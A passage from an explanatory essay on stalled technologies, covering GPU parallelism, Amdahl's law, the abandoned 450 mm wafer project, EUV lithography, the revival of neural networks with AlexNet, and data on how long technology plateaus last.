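Graphics processors (GPUs) combine both approaches. They have to calculate the colours of millions of pixels many times a second, and each pixel needs much the same arithmetic, so a GPU has many simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Gelsinger had predicted that a processor would perform a trillion operations a second by 2010. In 2008, AMD sold a $199 graphics card that could do this, though only for work that suited it. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has up to 16,896 of these arithmetic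 units, running at less than 2 GHz.

Neural networks also need the same simple arithmetic on huge tables of numbers, and researchers later found that GPUs could train them far faster than ordinary processors. Chip makers had developed GPUs mainly for video games, so the people training neural networks got much of this hardware without paying for its early development.

The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by energy efficiency, measured in calculations per second per watt. The top figure rose from 0.36 billion on the first list, in November 2007, to 72.7 billion in June 2025. That is a 200-fold improvement, or about 35% a year, which is faster than clock speed rose before 2004. The June 2025 leader had also led the list a year earlier with the same figure, but a flat year is common even in metrics that are improving quickly. The list uses a test that splits easily across thousands of processors,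 so it shows parallel computing at its best.

Ordinary processors have improved more slowly. In a 2023 commentary in Fortune, the computer engineer Rakesh Kumar wrote that they were improving by 10 to 15% a year, and that a given program often gains much less.

### Amdahl's law

Extra cores can't help with steps that have to happen one after another. A weather model can divide the map among many cores, but it has to finish calculating the weather at noon before it can start on five past twelve. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out how severe this limit is. If a share q of a program's running time is sequential and the rest divides perfectly among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

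**1 / (q + (1 − q)/n)**

Take a program that needs 100 minutes on one core, 10 of them for sequential work.

| Cores | Sequential part (minutes) | Parallel part (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 45 | 55 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 10 | 11.3 | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| 24 | 10 | 3.8 | 13.8 | 7.3 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 9.9 |

No number of cores can make this program more than ten times as fast. But doubling the clock speed would halve the running time of both parts, as long as memory kept up.

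John Gustafson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, replied in 1988 that people with bigger computers tend to solve bigger problems, and that often only the parallel part grows. With 24 cores, the user in the example could give the program 24 times as much parallel work and still get an answer in 100 minutes. One core would need 2,170 minutes for the same job, so the speedup is almost 22 instead of 7.3. This works well for weather forecasts, where a finer map is useful, and for neural networks, which researchers can make larger. It doesn't help someone who needs the answer to the original problem in less than ten minutes.

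## 450 mm silicon wafers: a generation nobody would pay for

When clock speeds stalled, chip makers kept lowering the cost of each transistor, mostly by making transistors smaller. They could also cut costs by using larger *wafers*, the thin discs of very pure silicon on which factories build many chips at once before sawing them apart. The industry had moved to a larger wafer about once a decade. The next size, 450 mm in diameter, was due from 2012 but never arrived. The most advanced chips still come from 300 mm wafers, which the industry adopted in 2001.

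### Why larger wafers make cheaper chips

A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one, but it holds about 2.3 times as many chips because its curved edge wastes a smaller share of the silicon.

How much a larger wafer saves depends on the machine. A furnace treats the whole surface at once, so a large wafer takes about as long as a small one. A lithography scanner, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, works on one small rectangle at a time. If a 300 mm wafer has 100 rectangles, a 450 mm wafer has 225 and takes more than twice as long to pattern, so the scanner saves time only on loading.

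George (2009), in *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers on the Global Semiconductor Equipment Supply*, gives an estimate by ISMI, a research group backed by chip makers. The estimate assumes that machines for 450 mm wafers cost 1.3 times as much and produce 2.3 times as many chips.

| Part of the manufacturing cost | Share at 300 mm | Change per chip at 450 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 50% | −45% |
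| Labour and materials | 24% | −45% |
| Power and maintenance | 19% | −45% |
| Blank wafers | 7% | +135% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **−32%** |

The companies that make the machines thought this was far too optimistic. Ellis (2010), an executive at their trade association, SEMI, argued that scanners and similar machines would produce only 1.24 times as many chips on average. Jones (2010), in *Setting the record straight on 450mm vs. 300mm*, put that figure into a cost model and found that the projected saving for 2015 fell from 29% to 14%. The saving could later reach 22% as blank wafers became cheaper.

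Ellis also pointed out that wafer processing makes up about 15% of the price of a finished processor, so even a 30% saving on it would cut the price by only about 5%.

### Who paid for the earlier moves

The chip makers Intel and IBM led the earlier moves to 150 mm and 200 mm wafers, respectively, and paid for much of the work, according to a later article by Jones quoted in *Whatever Happened to 450mm Wafers?* (McLellan, 2022). For 300 mm, toolmakers agreed to pay for developing the machines, while chip makers paid for testing them. The research firm VLSI Research estimated that developing 300 mm cost $11.6 billion, compared with $1.3 billion for 200 mm.

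The move to 300 mm wafers went badly for toolmakers. The industry planned to start production in 1998, but chip makers postponed their orders when the Asian financial crisis began. By the time they were ready to buy, the machines were out of date and toolmakers had to redesign them. Orders surged in 2000, just before the dot-com crash. George reports that toolmakers, who had started investing as early as 1993, were only beginning to see a return in 2009.

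Chip makers remembered the move to 300 mm wafers differently. Intel (1999) had expected it to cut manufacturing costs by 30%, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, benefited greatly from adopting the wafers early.

### From the 2008 plan to the end of the consortium

In May 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced a target of 2012 for a 450 mm pilot line. TSMC (2008) noted that the first 200 mm factories had opened in 1991 and that the move to 300 mm had begun in 2001, so the date fit the usual ten-year interval. Many people in the industry were already doubtful. In a 2007 survey reported by Silicon Semiconductor, nearly 40% of respondents said 450 mm wafers would never happen.

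In 2011 Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries agreed to develop 450 mm wafer technology together in Albany, New York. Electronics Weekly's *450mm Focus Goes West* puts their planned investment at more than $4.8 billion. The project became the Global 450mm Consortium, or G450C. In 2012 Intel also agreed to help pay for 450 mm scanners at ASML, the Dutch market leader in lithography machines.

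TSMC then changed its mind. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, who ran TSMC's research, says he told its founder, Morris Chang, in about March 2013 that the company should stop promoting 450 mm. Chang sent him to ask the large toolmakers for their views. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research all opposed 450 mm, and Tokyo Electron refused to see him. Chang held at least ten internal meetings before agreeing to stop.

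In July 2013, ASML brought Intel, Samsung and TSMC together in a private room at a trade show in San Francisco. Intel's head of manufacturing, Bill Holt, urged everyone to share the cost. Chiang replied that TSMC's priority was advanced technology, which meant smaller transistors. By Chiang's account, Holt walked away angry, Samsung's representatives said nothing, and Intel announced the same priority the next day.

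In December 2013, news broke that ASML had stopped work on 450 mm scanners (SemiAccurate's *ASML stops 450mm dead*, 2013). An ASML spokesperson called it a pause until customer demand and its timing were clear (Silicon Semiconductor's *WWK*). In 2014 Intel, which had idle capacity and an empty factory building, took its staff off the project. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reported that the consortium wound down at the end of 2016, when its members declined an optional second phase.

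### No physical barrier

The technology mostly worked. In July 2014 the consortium and the Japanese scanner maker Nikon showed the first 450 mm wafers with a complete circuit pattern (SUNY Poly's *World's First Fully Patterned 450mm Wafers Unveiled at SEMICON West* (2014)). G450C's general manager, Paul Farrar, had reported good results from etching, coating, polishing and furnaces. According to Semiconductor Digest, he told an industry meeting that he didn't expect to find "fundamental technology limiters", but added that "if this isn't cheaper, no one is going to do it".

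Physics did reduce the saving from larger wafers, because a scanner has to expose every part of the wafer. Experience with 300 mm suggests that engineers could have recovered some of that lost saving. According to Farrar's figures, reported by SemiWiki, lithography on 300 mm wafers was 1.32 times as fast as on 200 mm wafers at first, and 2.15 times as fast five years later.

The engineering therefore had a reasonably high p in the investment rule. The problems were the cost, C, and the share of the value that toolmakers could expect to capture, s.

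### Why toolmakers waited for each other

A chip factory needs machines for etching, coating, polishing, lithography, inspection and more, and it can't process 450 mm wafers until every one of those machines can handle them. No toolmaker sold the full set, so a company that finished its 450 mm machine on time could still have no customers because another company hadn't finished its own.

Suppose two toolmakers each make a machine that every 450 mm factory needs. Developing a larger version costs each company $1 billion. The table shows what each would gain or lose, depending on how much extra profit the new machines bring in before development costs.

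| Extra profit for each toolmaker | Both develop | Only one develops | Neither develops |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5bn | +$0.5bn each | −$1bn for that company | $0 |
| $0.6bn | −$0.4bn each | −$1bn for that company | $0 |
| $0.6bn, and chip makers pay $0.75bn of each company's development | +$0.35bn each | −$0.25bn for that company | $0 |

If the extra profit is $1.5 billion, each company gains from developing only if the other does too. Each should go ahead if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If each expects the other to wait, both wait, and their expectations prove correct.

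The more companies a toolmaker depends on, the more it has to trust each of them to deliver. George counts 39 major kinds of machine. If a toolmaker depends on 20 other companies, and each is independently 95% likely to deliver, the chance that all of them do is 36%. For that chance to reach two-thirds, each would have to be 98% likely to deliver.

If the extra profit is only $0.6 billion, even perfect trust between the two companies doesn't help, because both lose money when both develop. Toolmakers had good reason to think they were in this position. A chip maker that would otherwise buy 100 machines for $10 million each needs only about 43 if the new machines turn out 2.3 times as many chips. At $13 million each, it spends about $560 million instead of $1 billion, and most of what it saves is revenue that toolmakers lose.

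The largest chip makers replied that cheaper chips would increase demand, so toolmakers would eventually sell more machines. George tested this with a model in which 450 mm wafers raised demand by 15%. In the two scenarios George considered most realistic, toolmakers as a group were still $15 billion and $20 billion worse off in present value. The model exaggerates the damage by subtracting lost revenue rather than lost profit, since toolmakers also spend less when they build fewer machines. But it also assumes development costs of just under $3 billion, while VLSI Research and Jones's firm, IC Knowledge, estimated $25 billion to $30 billion.

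George nevertheless concluded that toolmakers should go ahead, because there were too many of them and the move would force the weaker ones to merge or leave, letting the survivors earn more. This argument was reasonable for a company that was sure to survive, but it was a poor way to persuade the others.

Competition still gave toolmakers some reason to develop 450 mm machines. If the industry moved to the larger wafers, a company without a machine would lose customers to a competitor that had one. George compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting even though all of them do better if nobody does. But a toolmaker that was the only one to develop a 450 mm machine would gain nothing, because its customers couldn't build a factory with that machine alone. The pressure to develop became strong only once a company expected most of the others to develop too.

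Chip makers could have paid to make development profitable for both toolmakers. In the last row of the table, this takes $1.5 billion, which is worthwhile if cheaper chips save them $3 billion. But each chip maker would prefer the others to pay, since toolmakers sell to everyone. Ellis complained in 2010 that supporters of 450 mm hadn't put in enough money to show they had "skin in the game". Five chip makers later promised $4.8 billion in New York, less than a fifth of the estimated cost.

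### Was the consensus right?

By 2013 TSMC and the large toolmakers, including ASML, all doubted that 450 mm was worth funding. This looks like investor consensus, but their doubt could have been either correct or self-fulfilling.

Good evidence supports the toolmakers' judgment about their own returns. They had recently been through the move to 300 mm wafers, the new machines would probably have reduced their sales, and few customers were left to buy them. Only three chip makers had announced support for 450 mm by 2010. Even Jones, who expected 450 mm wafers to be cheaper, described the return for toolmakers as "uncertain at best".

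For the industry as a whole, the answer is much less clear. Reuters' *Intel bankrolls next-gen chipmaking, buys into ASML for $4.1 billion* (2012) put Intel's possible saving at about $2 billion a year. If Samsung and TSMC had each saved as much, the total would have been $6 billion a year, against development costs of at least $25 billion. But ASML didn't expect commercial production before 2018, according to DV Hardware's *Foundries no longer keen to switch to 450mm wafers, may be delayed* (2017). At a 10% discount rate, ten years of savings starting in 2018 would have been worth about $21 billion in 2012, and 24 years of savings about $30 billion. An old industry study found that a wafer size usually lasts 24 years. On these rough numbers, the project was close to breaking even, and a small change in the saving or the delay could have meant a gain or a loss.

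The main evidence that the consensus was self-fulfilling is how the project ended. ASML was waiting for clear demand from chip makers, who couldn't commit to building factories without machines. As each company withdrew, the others had less reason to stay. G. Dan Hutcheson, who ran VLSI Research, said in 2017 that 450 mm might come back if toolmakers could reach a consensus, which suggests he didn't see the technology itself as the main problem.

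TSMC had different reasons. Chiang regarded larger wafers as a way for big companies to squeeze out small ones, because toolmakers would stop offering their latest technology for the older size. This had suited TSMC when its rivals were smaller, but by 2013 its main rivals were Intel and Samsung, both larger. Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000 research engineers to TSMC's 6,000, and that 450 mm would occupy 3,000 at each. That would leave TSMC with 3,000 to compete against Intel's 5,000 on everything else.

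van Gerven, in *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, concludes that this rivalry killed the project, and not its cost. It probably explains the timing. But Chiang was recalling private meetings nine years later, and the toolmakers he consulted already opposed the project for their own reasons. If TSMC had stayed, somebody would still have had to pay them.

The consensus was therefore probably correct about toolmakers' profits, and its prediction about demand was probably partly self-fulfilling. Sharing the costs differently might have rescued the project, although the total gain may have been too small to justify the effort.

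### Why extreme ultraviolet lithography survived

Extreme ultraviolet lithography, or EUV, was also late, expensive and widely doubted. It prints finer patterns than older scanners because it uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from hot tin plasma.

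EUV had worse engineering problems than 450 mm wafers. Intel had planned to use EUV in the mid-2000s, but it found ways to keep using conventional scanners and had dropped EUV from its plans by 2003, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Plows $4.1 billion Into Next-Gen Chip Production*. Even at the end of 2013, ASML reported that its EUV machines could process at most 50 wafers an hour. Its best conventional scanner could process more than 250.

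In July 2012 ASML invited its largest customers to buy shares and help fund its research. Samsung completed the programme that August.

| Company | Stake in ASML | Paid for shares | Research funding over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 15% | €2.51bn | €829m |
| TSMC | 5% | €838m | €276m |
| Samsung | 3% | €503m | €276m |
| **Total** | **23%** | **€3.85bn** | **€1.38bn** |

ASML passed all the money from the share sale on to its other shareholders, so none of it paid for research (ASML, 2012). The shares gave the three chip makers a part of ASML's future profits, so if EUV machines turned out to be very expensive, they would get some of the money back as owners. The €1.38 billion of research funding lowered ASML's own cost, and Intel's promise to order machines in advance reduced the risk that ASML would develop something nobody bought.

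The co-investment programme covered both 450 mm scanners and EUV. Intel set aside €553 million for 450 mm and only €277 million for EUV, according to ASML (2012), so the co-investment can't by itself explain why EUV succeeded and 450 mm didn't.

EUV needed far fewer companies to act together than 450 mm wafers did. ASML had to build one kind of machine, and its suppliers had to provide a brighter light source, new masks (the plates that carry the circuit pattern) and new light-sensitive coatings. When the light source fell behind, ASML bought Cymer, the company developing it, in 2013. No toolmaker could have bought all the companies it needed for 450 mm. Chip makers could also install EUV machines in their existing 300 mm factories and at first use them for only a few layers of each chip.

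ASML also had more to gain from EUV than from 450 mm. It had no serious competitor in EUV, so it could charge a high price and keep much of the value, while a 450 mm scanner would have been little more productive than a 300 mm one. Chip makers also needed EUV more than they needed larger wafers. Without it, they had to print each fine layer in several passes with older scanners, and those extra passes became more expensive as transistors shrank. TSMC told Intel that it would put advanced technology, which needed EUV, ahead of 450 mm.

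Samsung began making chips with EUV in 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019. Intel had provided 60% of the research funding but didn't use EUV in large-scale production until 2023. It was an early adopter of the next version of EUV, which prints finer patterns. ASML (2026) reports that these newer machines have processed more than a million wafers, including test wafers, and that Intel uses them for some layers of chips in volume production.

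Nobody knows whether EUV would have failed without the co-investment. ASML had been shipping trial machines since 2010 and would probably have continued for a while. The funding and advance orders made it easier to keep going through several more years of delays.

### Larger panels instead of larger wafers

By 2022 the only 450 mm production line had closed, and McLellan knew of no research on new 450 mm machines. No major chip maker is known to have restarted the project since.

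Chip companies have instead been moving to larger areas in packaging, the stage that connects finished chips to each other and to a circuit board. Samsung, TSMC and others have worked on replacing round wafers with rectangular panels at this stage. One common size, 510 by 515 mm, has 3.7 times the area of a 300 mm wafer.

The panel's shape helps as well as its size. Packages for AI processors sit on large square bases. A 300 mm wafer fits only four bases that are 100 mm across, which use 57% of its area, while the panel fits 25, which use 95%. Panels still need new equipment and common standards, but a company can adopt them for packaging without replacing the machines that make transistors.

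## Neural networks before 2012: a stall that ended

Nobody knows whether chip makers were right to give up on 450 mm wafers, because nobody built a factory for them. Most AI researchers and funders had also given up on neural networks by about 1970, but a minority kept working on them, so that decision was eventually tested. In 2012, a neural network beat every rival method at recognising objects in photographs.

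A *neural network* is a program, or sometimes a machine, made of many simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the results and sends out a signal that depends on the total. Researchers show the network examples instead of writing rules for the task, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until most of the outputs are right.

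### Rosenblatt's perceptron

In July 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Office of Naval Research, which funded him, presented a neural network called the *perceptron* to the press. The perceptron, simulated on a $2 million IBM computer, learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right of a field, and was right in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

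For *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) drew on interviews with many of the people involved. He points out that the perceptron compared images only by how much they overlapped, so it couldn't have told squares from triangles of about the same size if they appeared in random positions.

Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights solves a task, his training procedure will find a solution after a finite number of corrections. But some very simple tasks have no such weights. One is "exclusive-or", where the output should be on if exactly one of two inputs is on.

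| Input A | Input B | "And" | "Exclusive-or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a single unit has two inputs with weights a and b, and turns on when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold t. For "and", weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5 work. For "exclusive-or", the unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so t can't be negative. It must turn on for either input alone, so a > t and b > t. But then a + b > 2t, which is at least t, so whatever the weights, the unit also turns on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

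An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit turns on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. Researchers knew by 1961 that extra layers removed the limit, but they had no reliable way to train them. When the output was wrong, they couldn't tell which of the earlier weights to change.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) analysed networks with one layer of adjustable weights, in which each intermediate unit takes input from only part of the image. They proved that such a network can't determine whether the number of black dots is odd or even unless at least one unit takes input from the whole image. To determine whether a figure is in one piece, units must take input from more and more points as the image grows. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

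Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people can't do these things at a glance either. This was a fair point about the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it did little to help anyone who wanted a useful machine.

The proofs didn't cover networks with several layers of adjustable weights. For those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many people took the book as proof that the whole approach was dead. Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* accepts that the book showed "something much less than this", and that it misled readers by suggesting that one-layer networks were the heart of the field. Minsky joked in 1994 that the book was "often cited but never read" (Liu 2023, *Reading Perceptrons*).

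The book also came too late to have caused the first collapse. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow's group gave up on neural networks in the mid-1960s. Widrow told Olazaran that they had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training networks with several layers. At about the same time, a group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of money for its network and switched to *symbolic AI*, which programs computers with explicit rules and facts. Marvin Denicoff, then at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before 1969. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give projects hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, but it backed symbolic AI.

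Minsky and Papert were leading figures in symbolic AI, which competed with neural networks for funding, and Papert later admitted that they had partly wanted to stop neural networks from using up that money. This doesn't weaken their proofs, but it makes their guess about larger networks less trustworthy.

### The AI winters

An *AI winter* is a period when funding and enthusiasm for AI fall sharply. Popular histories usually describe two. The first began around 1974, after the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for a British research council and the US Congress barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military use.

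*There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, disputes this account. The AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. A few famous laboratories may have suffered while the field as a whole expanded.

Nobody disputes the second AI winter, which followed heavy spending by companies and governments in the 1980s on *expert systems*, programs that applied hundreds of hand-written rules to jobs such as configuring computers. The systems needed expensive specialists to maintain them, and the market collapsed at the end of the decade, as *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM explains.

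Both winters mainly affected symbolic AI. Neural networks had lost most of their support before the first, and in the United States they gained little from the boom before the second. A popular 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to train a random network had met "with any degree of success".

### Backpropagation and another period of neglect

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in a Nature paper how to train several layers. The method, *backpropagation*, runs an example through the network and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards, layer by layer, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for many examples.

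Backpropagation needs units whose output changes smoothly. Rosenblatt's units were either on or off, so a tiny change in a weight usually left the output unchanged and gave no indication of which way to adjust the weight. The calculus behind backpropagation was centuries old, and Paul Werbos had described a version of the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

Bell Labs used backpropagation to read handwritten digits, and in 1996 its technology went into commercial cheque-reading machines. But neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* reports that neither neural networks nor symbolic AI was fashionable by the 1990s, because both seemed to have failed. Other statistical methods were easier to train and often did as well on the small datasets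 then available.

Some results should have made the sceptics reconsider. In 2009, Hinton and two students spent a few months at Microsoft applying neural networks to speech recognition and matched the performance of a system the company had worked on for more than ten years.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into categories. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest using about 1.2 million of the photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each picture, and its error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong.

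| Year | Entry | Deep neural network? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner (NEC) | No | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner (Xerox) | No | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up (University of Tokyo) | No | 26.2% |
| 2012 | Winner (AlexNet) | Yes | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Winner (Clarifai) | Yes | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Winner (GoogLeNet) | Yes | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Winner (ResNet) | Yes | 3.57% |
| 2017 | Winner (SENet) | Yes | 2.25% |

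The figures up to 2014 come from the contest's report, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human's error rate at about 5%. AlexNet, by Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, had an error rate almost ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. The runner-up did slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the older methods had hardly improved in a year.

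AlexNet was the only deep neural network in the 2012 contest, and nobody had entered one in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). In 2013 the vast majority of entries used them.

### Could it have worked earlier?

AlexNet was the same kind of network as those that read cheques at Bell Labs, but much larger. It had 60 million weights and ran on graphics processors. It also used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples.

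Computing power is the easiest of these to compare with what earlier researchers had. Training AlexNet took about 90 passes through 1.2 million images, at more than 4 billion arithmetic operations per image, or roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in total. The table shows how long this would have taken on earlier machines running constantly at full speed. Real training runs below full speed, and AlexNet's took five to six days.

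| Year | Machine | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | IBM 704, used for the perceptron demonstration | 12,000 | 1.3 million years |
| 1969 | CDC 7600 supercomputer | 36 million | 440 years |
| 1985 | Cray-2 supercomputer | 1.9 billion | 8 years |
| 1997 | ASCI Red supercomputer | 1 trillion | 6 days |
| 2012 | Two graphics cards for home computers | 3 trillion | 2 days |

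These numbers support the view that the sceptics of the 1960s were right about their own time, since AlexNet could not have been built in 1969 at any price. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the perceptron controversy* argues that neural networks twenty years earlier would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a large machine would have been "pointless" with the hardware of the time.

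Data was a problem too. ImageNet's creators could collect photographs from the web and pay people online to label them. In 1997, a funder would also have had to pay for much of the collecting and scanning. But if each picture had cost $5, 1.2 million would have cost $6 million, much less than ASCI Red.

The main argument for blaming the consensus against neural networks is that it may have delayed better training methods. Discovering backpropagation required no new hardware, so more people working on the problem might have found it sooner. Minsky boasted in 1981 that thousands of papers on perceptrons had appeared before 1969 and that "our book put a stop to those". He exaggerated, because researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States carried on through the 1970s. But they were few and isolated, and new students had little reason to join them.

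Olazaran goes further and argues that the evidence did not force researchers to abandon neural networks. He thinks the sceptics won largely because they had better support, including ARPA's backing and fast-improving digital computers. He is right that a proof about single-layer networks did not apply to networks with several layers. But his own interviews show that several capable groups had tried to train networks with more layers and failed, which was a good reason to work on something else.

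How long the consensus delayed neural networks therefore depends on how much a believer would have been willing to spend on them. Cheap graphics processors and ImageNet were both available by about 2010, so a team with the right training methods could have won the ImageNet contest two years before AlexNet did. A government willing to lend a supercomputer might have got a similar result in the late 1990s, although programmers would have struggled to keep thousands of processors busy. These dates suggest a delay of between two and fifteen years for a network like AlexNet. Smaller networks, such as the cheque reader, might also have arrived earlier if more people had worked on training methods in the 1970s.

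In the investment rule, C fell enormously while the basic idea changed much less. Most of the money that drove this fall came from people who had no interest in neural networks, such as buyers of video games. A plateau can end when a neighbouring technology lowers the cost, and people who know only the stalled technology may not expect it.

The experts wrongly extended what they knew about small networks on slow computers to neural networks of every size. Their agreement was evidence that the next step would be hard, but poor evidence that neural networks had reached a permanent limit.

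### The ideas that stayed dead

Neural networks are famous partly because they recovered from a stall. Suppose funders abandon 100 ideas and five of them later succeed. If people remember only those five, the funders seem to have been wrong every time, even though they were right about the other 95. Nobody has a complete list of abandoned ideas, so the share that later succeeded is unknown.

AI has many candidates for the 95. When the researcher Michael Wooldridge told a colleague he planned to tell the field's story through its failed ideas, she warned it would be "a bloody long book".

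Persistence doesn't always succeed either. In the 1980s Doug Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as rules until a computer had enough to learn the rest by reading. He estimated this would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, according to Communications of the ACM, without achieving what Lenat hoped.

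## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the six cases and shows which term of the investment rule did most to stop improvement in each: the chance of success (p), the value to users (V), the investor's share of that value (s) or the cost (C).

| Case | What stalled | Term that failed | Did the function keep improving? | What ended the stall, or might |
|---|---|---|---|---|
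| Zipper | Basic layout, ease of use | C: factories would need new sewing machines | Yes: cheaper and lighter | Suppliers that lease out the machines, starting with expensive clothes |
| Home printer | Speed, reliability | s: makers earned their money from ink | Partly: cheaper printers, and screens replaced many printouts | Ink tanks cut the cost per page, but jams and clogs remain |
| Aircraft | Speed | C and V: more fuel for less time saved | Yes: cheaper and safer | Quieter booms, and passengers who will pay much more for speed |
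| Processor | Clock speed | C: heat, once voltages stopped falling | Yes, for work that several cores can share | Nothing so far |
| 450 mm wafer | Wafer size | s and C: toolmakers would pay and chip makers would gain | Yes: smaller transistors | Chip makers paying more of the toolmakers' costs |
| Neural networks | The tasks they could learn | p and C: no good training method and too little computing power | Partly: other kinds of program did some of the jobs | Cheap graphics processors, online photographs and better training |

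No law of physics forbade the next step in any of these cases. An uncrewed ramjet had flown faster than the SR-71, hobbyists ran Pentium 4s well above the speed at which Intel stopped, and 450 mm wafers worked in trials. The next step was usually possible but cost more than the people paying for it could expect to earn from it. They usually found another way to improve the same function.

This finding is weaker than it sounds, because almost any project that nobody funds fails the investment rule by definition. The rule explains a stall only if we have separate evidence about the term that failed. That evidence is good for aircraft, since airlines turned down even the Sonic Cruiser, which needed no new kind of engine. The evidence for the zipper comes from a few clothing makers and YKK's decision to lease out its machines.

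Whether the function kept improving can also depend on the user. It improved much less for people whose programs can't be split among cores. A chart in *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) shows that gains in the speed of such programs have stopped or slowed sharply, along with gains in clock speed.

Neural networks fit the finding worst. Nobody could have built AlexNet in 1969 on any budget, even though physics allowed it. Money moved to other methods, but by 2012 those had almost stopped getting better at recognising photographs. Neural network researchers were waiting for hardware from another industry, and such a wait can look just like a physical limit.

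### How long plateaus last

Six well-known stalls can't show how often technologies stall or for how long. AI Impacts looked at eleven long data series and found 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21 years. The 23 periods of progress averaged 20 years.

| Measure | Years covered | Start and length of each plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor fuel efficiency | 1920–1970 | 1940, 30 years (unfinished) |
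| Pulling force of locomotives | 1904–1967 | 1955, 10 years |
| Efficiency of steam power plants | 1920–1970 | 1933, 5 years; 1943, 5 years; 1960, 10 years (unfinished) |
| Greatest altitude reached by a person | 1920–2023 | 1935, 16 years; 1970, 53 years (unfinished) |
| Land speed record | 1898–1997 | 1909, 12 years; 1939, 24 years; 1970, 27 years |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963, 46 years |
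| Highest superconducting temperature | 1910–2020 | 1988, 27 years |
| Particle accelerator energy | 1930–2010 | 1935, 5 years; 1960, 20 years (both only slowdowns) |
| Brightest artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943, 17 years; 1976, 19 years |
| Optical fibre (data rate × distance) | 1975–2000 | 1985, 5 years |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937, 45 years |

AI Impacts found the plateaus by eye and did no statistical analysis, so another reader might count them differently. Without the two slowdowns in particle accelerators, the average is 22 years. At least three plateaus were still going when the data ended, so the true average is longer.

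Some of the plateaus have causes that the investment rule doesn't cover. AI Impacts notes that several fall in the Second World War, when governments moved researchers to other work. Plateaus can also follow fast progress. Lasers made the brightest artificial light ten billion times brighter in 16 years, and then the record didn't change for 19 years.

Most of these plateaus ended, but this doesn't mean that most stalled technologies recover. Eight of the eleven series come from an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden jumps in progress, and a metric that jumps has often been flat beforehand. Most of the series also track records, which stay flat until somebody pays to break them.

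Other collections have different biases. Studies of products on sale leave out those that never reached a shop, and studies of patents leave out fields where few people file them. A fair sample would start from a list of technologies drawn up decades ago, before anyone knew which would stall, but none of the studies here uses such a list.

### Steps instead of a single S-curve

In 2005 the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies in four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong, they found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement in between, rather than along a single S-curve. Sood and Tellis describe, for example, how gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc lamps, then took the lead again after almost 20 years. Anyone who had fitted an S-curve to the flat period would have concluded that gas-discharge lamps had stopped improving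 for good.

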